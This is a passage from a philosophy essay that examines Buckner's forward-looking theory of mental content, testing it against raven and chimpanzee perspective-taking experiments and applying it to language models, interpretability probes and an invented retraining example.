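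The ravens also failed a harder test, in which each peephole gave a view of only part of the room, so a bird could have hidden its food out of sight. On average the birds made 2.78 hiding places outside the view and 1.78 inside it, which is not a significant difference. They could still represent seeing, because on Buckner's theory an animal can represent a property that it doesn't yet track well. But if they do, the theory implies that they would get better at tracking it with suitable experience, which the experiment didn't test.

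### How merging could produce the result

Buckner explains the result by compression, the merging of patterns that predict the same outcomes. A raven already knows that watching another animal hide food in the open lets the watcher find it. During training it learns that watching through a peephole has the same effect. This probably surprises the raven, and the surprise would let the two patterns merge quickly. Whatever the raven had learned about being watched in the open, including that watchers steal, then applies to peepholes too, so it can guard its food the first time it hides any near an open peephole.

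Merging the training and test situations helps only if the raven's representation already treats seeing and being seen as the same relation with the roles reversed. In training, the raven looked through the hole, but in the test another bird might have been looking at the raven. Buckner writes both situations as "A sees B", which assumes that the relation is the same. Nothing in Gluck and Myers's model shows how a network would acquire such a representation, yet the two sides disagree mostly about the move from "I can see" to "it can see".

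### The sceptics' reply

Buckner lists Lurz (2017) among those the experiment did not persuade. Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020), in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, argue that the peephole did not remove the old problem, because an animal doesn't need to see another to know that it is there. A gazelle that hears a growl in a thicket can represent a tiger and run. A raven could hear a bird in the next room, register that some spots there have a clear path to the hidden food, and allow for the possibility that the bird is at one of them. It would then guard the food without representing the other bird as seeing anything.

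Kuznar and colleagues add that representing seeing requires tracking clear paths, but not the reverse. The animals therefore have the simpler ability on either account, and Kuznar and colleagues think it is enough to explain the results. They doubt that any current type of test could produce results that this ability wouldn't explain.

They are right that the experiment doesn't show whether the ravens represent seeing or a clear path. But their account doesn't easily explain where the ravens hid their food. A raven that knew which spots had a clear path to them should have hidden more of its food out of line with the hole. Perhaps the ravens registered only that there was an opening with a bird on the other side. But someone who thinks the ravens represent seeing could equally say that they understand it only crudely.

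Buckner's theory suggests testing whether ravens can also stop responding to a cue, as the frog could not do with pellets. The ravens passed the earlier test by starting to respond to a peephole. In an interview with Brain Inspired, Buckner said that a raven which represents seeing would also stop responding to gaze if gaze no longer indicated seeing. Experimenters could let ravens learn that a particular rival never finds the food it faces, because something the ravens have themselves tried on blocks its sight. If the ravens relaxed around that rival but not around others, they would be tracking more than direction of gaze. Sceptics might describe the blocked sight as one more obstruction, but each such explanation would stretch the idea of a clear path further.

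### Chimpanzees, boxes and sticks

Buckner mentions a similar success with chimpanzees, in which the sign they had to learn was the colour of a box. He cites *Differing views* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2016), but that study used food sticks. His description fits an earlier paper by the same group, *The goggles experiment* (2015).

In the 2015 study, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from either of two boxes while a person sat opposite. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a fly-screen lid, which the chimpanzees could see through when it was open but not when it was closed. The person could see through the screen either way, and pulled the food back if she saw a chimpanzee's hand. With both lids closed, the animals could tell the boxes apart only by position and by a green frame on one of them. They chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, slightly but significantly more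 often than chance. In a control with an opaque and a transparent lid, they showed no preference after the person left the room.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, chimpanzees followed a masked person's gaze equally often whether they had learned that the mask was opaque or see-through. Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze-following may be too automatic in chimpanzees to reveal what they understand, and that competition brings out more of their abilities.

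The box experiment supports Buckner less well than he implies. The chimpanzees lost food whenever they chose the screened box, but they did no better in the second session than in the first. Karg and colleagues welcome this because it means the animals had not simply learned a rule about frames during the test. On Buckner's theory, however, improvement after mistakes is the main evidence of what a representation is about, and these chimpanzees did not improve, though twenty-four trials may have been too few.

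In the 2016 study, a chimpanzee chose between two sticks of equal length after a rival had secretly chosen. One stick looked longer from the rival's side, so the rival had probably taken it. The chimpanzees preferred that stick when alone, but picked it less often after the rival had chosen. This could mean that they understood the rival's mistaken view, or that they expected the rival to share their own preference. The experimenters then tested other chimpanzees with a new arrangement that removed the preference, and the effect disappeared. Karg and colleagues conclude that the first group had attributed their own preference to the rival. The result fits the explanation that animals extend their own experience to others, but it is not evidence that they represent how things look to someone else.

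### Whether only a forward-looking theorist could have predicted it

Buckner claims that only the forward-looking interpretation could have enabled researchers to devise the raven experiment and explain its result. In the University of Vienna press release *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitiors* (2016), Bugnyar says that discussions with philosophers, notably Buckner, prompted the study.

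The basic design is older, however, and came from a sceptic, Heyes, who did not need a forward-looking theory to think of it. According to Karg and colleagues, Heyes proposed in 1998 that an animal should first try on two pairs of mirrored goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that look the same except for the colour of their rims. The animal would then choose which of two people wearing the goggles to beg from. Daniel Povinelli, a co-author of the 2020 critique, later helped to refine the proposal. Both this design and the peephole experiment give an animal private experience of a new sign and test whether it applies that experience to others.

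A follower of Millikan could have predicted the result too. Ravens' precautions protected their food in the past by keeping rivals from seeing where it was. The state that triggers those precautions would therefore mean something like *a rival can see this*, even before the raven encounters a peephole. To predict the result, the theorist would only have to add that ravens learn well from their own experience.

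Buckner holds that this ability is part of what gives the state its content. If the ravens had kept failing despite many chances to learn from their mistakes, he would have had to stop saying that they represent seeing. A follower of Millikan could still have said so and concluded that ravens are poor learners.

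## What the theory implies for deep networks and interpretability

A raven's learning follows only one course, so no experiment can show every way it might have revised a representation. Artificial neural networks are easier to study in this respect. Engineers can save a network at any moment, make a hundred copies and train each one further to measure how a state would probably change. Buckner's paper barely discusses this. It sets aside networks that learn from labels, because whoever wrote the labels is an outside teacher. Buckner said more about AI near the end of his 2022 interview with Brain Inspired.

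### Coloured squares and frozen weights

Buckner sees the same dispute over AI that he saw over chimpanzees. Enthusiasts point to an impressive result, and sceptics call it pattern matching and point to a mistake they think no person would make. He doesn't think a mistake settles much by itself. University students who have just done well in a physics course still get simple physics problems wrong outside the classroom, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept of a cause. A theory of content has to specify which mistakes count against a system.

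Buckner's example was DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that made pictures from written descriptions. The AI critic Gary Marcus had complained that when he asked for blue squares in front of red ones, the model got the order and colours wrong. Its defenders replied that captions on the internet rarely describe such arrangements. Buckner suggested training the system further on scenes like these, with the system detecting its own errors, to see whether it improved. If it did, that would be a reason to say it represented the arrangement.

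Buckner would be more doubtful about applying his theory to a system whose learning was all supervised than to one that used the self-supervised learning recommended by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He said in 2022 that no leading system in use yet corrected itself in this way, though he expected one soon.

DALL-E 2 is long out of date, but a newer model's success with the squares wouldn't show what DALL-E 2 represented, because the newer model is a different system. Its makers may also have improved it by writing better captions. That would be correction by a teacher, and Buckner's question is whether DALL-E 2 would have corrected itself.

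The podcast's host then asked about a model that answers every question correctly but can no longer learn because engineers have frozen its weights. The host asked this together with the question about the old man next door. Buckner gave a single answer, about present dispositions to learn, and did not judge the frozen network separately.

Buckner's answer could support either view of a frozen network. Freezing a network may be like packing a glass in foam. The glass is still fragile, although it won't break, and the network would still change in the same ways if someone restarted its training. But the program that calculates errors and adjusts the weights is separate software that need not come with the finished model. Many things would change if someone attached the right machinery to them, and we don't say they are disposed to learn. If the training program is not part of the system, a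 frozen network is more like the patient whose hippocampus is gone. The foam comparison fits the interview better, but Buckner's definition requires that the *owner* of the representation do the learning, and it's unclear whether the owner is the network alone or the network together with its training program.

### What a language model's errors are about

Buckner did not apply the theory to language models in that discussion, so we have to infer what it implies for them. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and its error is usually measured as −log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The error is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if it gave that token 0.05. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable.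 This stage of training seems to meet Buckner's requirement, because the text itself supplies the correct answer and nobody has to label anything.

It's less clear whether these revisions lead a state towards something in the world or only towards a pattern in text. An animal receives only light, sound and the like, yet Buckner holds that its state can be about ducks, because ducks are why feathers and quacking occur together. Ducks are also why the words "feathers", "quack" and "pond" occur together, so by the same reasoning a state that tracks this cluster of words could be about ducks.

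However, an animal's prediction errors differ from a language model's. Suppose an animal expected a duck's quack not to echo, as a popular myth claims. It would eventually hear an echo, and its error would push it towards the truth. A language model that expected writers to repeat the myth would often be right, and expecting them to deny it would increase its error wherever they repeat it. Next-token training therefore pushes the model towards what the text says, even where the text is false. Where the text is true, training doesn't distinguish between the text and the world, so Buckner's theory can't determine which one the model's state is about. The model might still develop a state that tracks the truth, since that would help it predict careful writers, but training on text does not guarantee this.

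Correction within a conversation is a weaker candidate for revision. Suppose a user tells a model that the duck it described was a decoy, and the model gets this right for the rest of the conversation. Its weights haven't changed. The correction is just part of the text it is continuing, so it may make the same mistake in a new conversation, like the person with amnesia who meets the same decoy every morning. The user is also an outside teacher. If the model instead ran a program and saw an error message, the evidence would come from its own input, but the improvement still would not last.

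A revision could last in a system that writes notes to itself and reads them the next day. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many AI systems now combine a language model with memory and tools, and ask whether the content belongs to the model, a planning module, or the whole arrangement over time. On Buckner's theory, the whole system might revise its representations even though the network inside it never does.

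### Two theories that look to different stages of training

Philosophers who credit language models with content about the world have mostly explained that content by appeal to the models' history. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) set two conditions for such content, which they keep in the final version of 2026. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

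They think the first condition is easy to meet, even for a model that has only received text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because other people passed on information about it. A model gets information from text in a similar way.

For the second condition they rely mainly on *post-training*, in which developers adjust a text predictor to make it more useful. Human raters compare its answers and prefer the accurate ones, and training then favours the internal states that helped produce those answers. Since accuracy depends on how the world is, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. They are more tentative about *pre-training*, the earlier stage of next-token prediction, which they think can give states this function in limited domains such as board games.

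Buckner's theory would seem to fit pre-training better than fine-tuning on human ratings, the stage that gives Coelho Mollo and Millière their best argument. Pre-training relies on errors that the system can calculate from its own input, while a rater who marks one answer as better than another is the kind of outside teacher Buckner excludes.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper on teleosemantics, questions what the raters contribute. It argues that pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that post-training redirects them towards human beliefs. This raises the indeterminacy problem again, because if raters are usually right, an answer that matches the facts and one that matches the raters' beliefs earn the same reward in nearly every case. Where the raters believe the myth about ducks, they reward answers that repeat it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could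 reply that the raters are trying to reward truth, but the training process receives only their verdicts.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model has only a borrowed connection to the world. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the animal that has the representation also suffers from its errors. A language model succeeds when its text satisfies people who have their own contact with the world. I don't think a borrowed connection alone disqualifies the model, since our thoughts about uranium depend on one too.

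Cojocariu's other example is more persuasive. Settlers take a language model from Earth to Mars, where going outside means entering a near-vacuum and gravity is 0.38 of Earth's. The settlers start to use words such as "outside" and "heavy" differently, but the model keeps suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Its states change only in response to what people write about a world.

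Further training on the settlers' writing would revise the model's state for "outside" towards the Martian surroundings. On the forward-looking theory, if Mars is now the model's environment, the state was already about those surroundings when the ship landed, and the advice about fresh air was a mistake by the model's own standard. That judgment of the advice seems sensible, but it has the odd consequence that the journey changed the state's content while the weights stayed the same, as happened to the animal that moved to a pond full of decoys.

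Historical and forward-looking theories disagree most clearly about a network that gets its weights by accident. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network counterpart of Swampman, with the same weights as a trained language model but no training history. They say that its states have no content, although even a brief period of further training would begin to supply some. On Buckner's theory, the two networks' states have the same contents from the start if the same training program and data would revise them in the same way. No test on the weights could tell the networks apart, and Buckner would count that against the historical view. A defender of that view can answer that selection explains why the trained network works, whereas the other one works by luck.

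### What probes and interventions leave open

Researchers who study the inside of a network usually test for two things, which Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate with grammatical number in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. To find out whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, researchers first train a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict the number from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries the information.

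In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) says that a state R carries information about a feature z if knowing z makes R easier to predict. Formally, H(R) − H(R|z) must be greater than zero, where H measures our average uncertainty about R. This condition is close to Buckner's "indication" and just as easy to satisfy.

The model might carry information about grammatical number without using it, so researchers then remove that information and leave the rest of the activity as intact as they can. If the model now writes "the keys is", it was using the information to choose the verb.

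Millière and Buckner point out that neither test shows what would count as an error. A state can carry information and affect the output without being right or wrong about anything. To call it mistaken, we need a theory of what it is supposed to track, and they say theorists typically base this on a history of selection. They mention Buckner's own theory only in an endnote, as an alternative.

Once we have such a theory, researchers can run a third test. Suppose the subject is singular but the model writes a plural verb. Researchers can check whether the probe classifies the internal state as plural, and then push the state towards singular. If the verb becomes singular, the wrong internal state probably caused the wrong verb. This is good evidence of misrepresentation, but only if we already accept that the state is about number.

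Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes that were supposed to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something like "simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a vehicle, such as a direction in a network's activity, and for its content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Calling a direction "the truth feature" can make its content seem already established.

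Comparing networks doesn't settle what their states are about either. Some researchers have found that large models come to organise their inputs in similar ways, and suggest that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that neither a match between two systems nor a correlation shows what their states are about. A defender of structural theories might say that the match matters when the network uses it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that text-only models may well represent the world in this way, and treats whether they do as an empirical question.

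Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, shows what Buckner's theory could add. Researchers can use probes to read the state of the board from the network's activity, and when they change the activity for one square, its next move changes to suit the altered board. Later work suggests that the network relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent picture of the board. On Buckner's theory, what those rules represent depends on how further training would change them. If training would bring them into line with the board, they are already about the board, however roughly they track it. But the list of moves determines the board, so no amount of training could distinguish the content "this square is black" from "these moves make this square black".

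### A cow on the beach

An invented example shows where the theories disagree. Suppose a network learns, without labels, to fill in hidden patches of photographs, most of which show farms. One direction in its activity, N, responds strongly to cows on grass. Researchers show the network 400 new photographs, then retrain copies of it on the same task, using photographs of beaches as well as pastures. When N is inactive for a cow on a beach, the network fills a hidden patch with sand instead of legs, and this error drives the revision. The table gives the number of photographs that activate N.

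| Photographs | Before retraining | After, if N shifts towards cows | After, if N stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cows on grass | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| 100 cows on a beach | 20 | 93 | 20 |
| 100 empty pastures | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| 100 empty beaches | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before retraining, N is active for 148 photographs, of which 126 show grass and 116 show cows. So P(grass|N) is 0.85, P(cow|N) is 0.78, and P(cow on grass|N) is 0.65. If we assigned N the content it indicates best, we would choose *grass*. If we assigned it the content that gives the fewest errors, counting both misses and false alarms, we would choose *cow on grass*, which gives 56 errors, compared with 96 for *grass* and 116 for *cow*.

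Buckner's theory uses neither rule. If N shifts towards cows in most of the copies, it was already about cows before the retraining and made 116 mistakes. If N usually stays the same while the network develops a separate state for cows on beaches, N was about cows on grass and made 56 mistakes. N might also settle on a property we have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that networks may well have such alien contents, since they learn so differently from us.

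On a historical theory, N's content depends on why the original training kept N. N helped the network to fill in cows in the farm photographs. Nearly all of those cows stood on grass, so *cow* and *cow on grass* both explain N's success. Artiga's rule would probably select *cow*, since being a cow explains why the legs, horns and udder occur together. Either way, the retraining cannot change what N meant beforehand. It can only make N better at its old function or give it a new one.

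Both theories can therefore accept any result in the table. They disagree about which of the early responses were mistakes. Buckner would say his contents are more useful because they predict how N will change, but we haven't predicted anything if we have to retrain the network to discover the content. A fairer test, like the raven experiment, would use a situation the network has not encountered. Researchers could retrain the network on beaches until N begins to shift, conclude that N is about cows, and predict that N will also respond to cows in snow.

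The choice of photographs is a more serious difficulty. If the researchers had retrained the copies only on photographs of farms, N would probably have stayed as it was, and the theory would imply that N was about cows on grass. An animal lives in a particular environment, but a network's environment during training is whatever data someone gives it. Treating the data it originally learned from as its proper environment would make the content depend on the past again.

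We also need to know that N is still the same vehicle after retraining. Researchers could apply Buckner's closest-pattern rule by showing the same photographs to each saved version of the network. But the tools that divide a network's activity into features don't give a unique answer. Williams and colleagues note that a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, finds more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. So N might seem to shift towards cows under one setting and split in two under another.

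Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to follow chains of variables in simple programs. For example, the network had to find the value of *b* given that *a* is 3 and *b* equals *a*. It began with shallow rules of thumb and later developed a general method. Buckner could say that the network's early states were about the variables' values all along if those states gradually became part of the general method, but not if new states replaced them. The network's score would rise in either case, so researchers would have to follow the individual states through training to tell which had happened.
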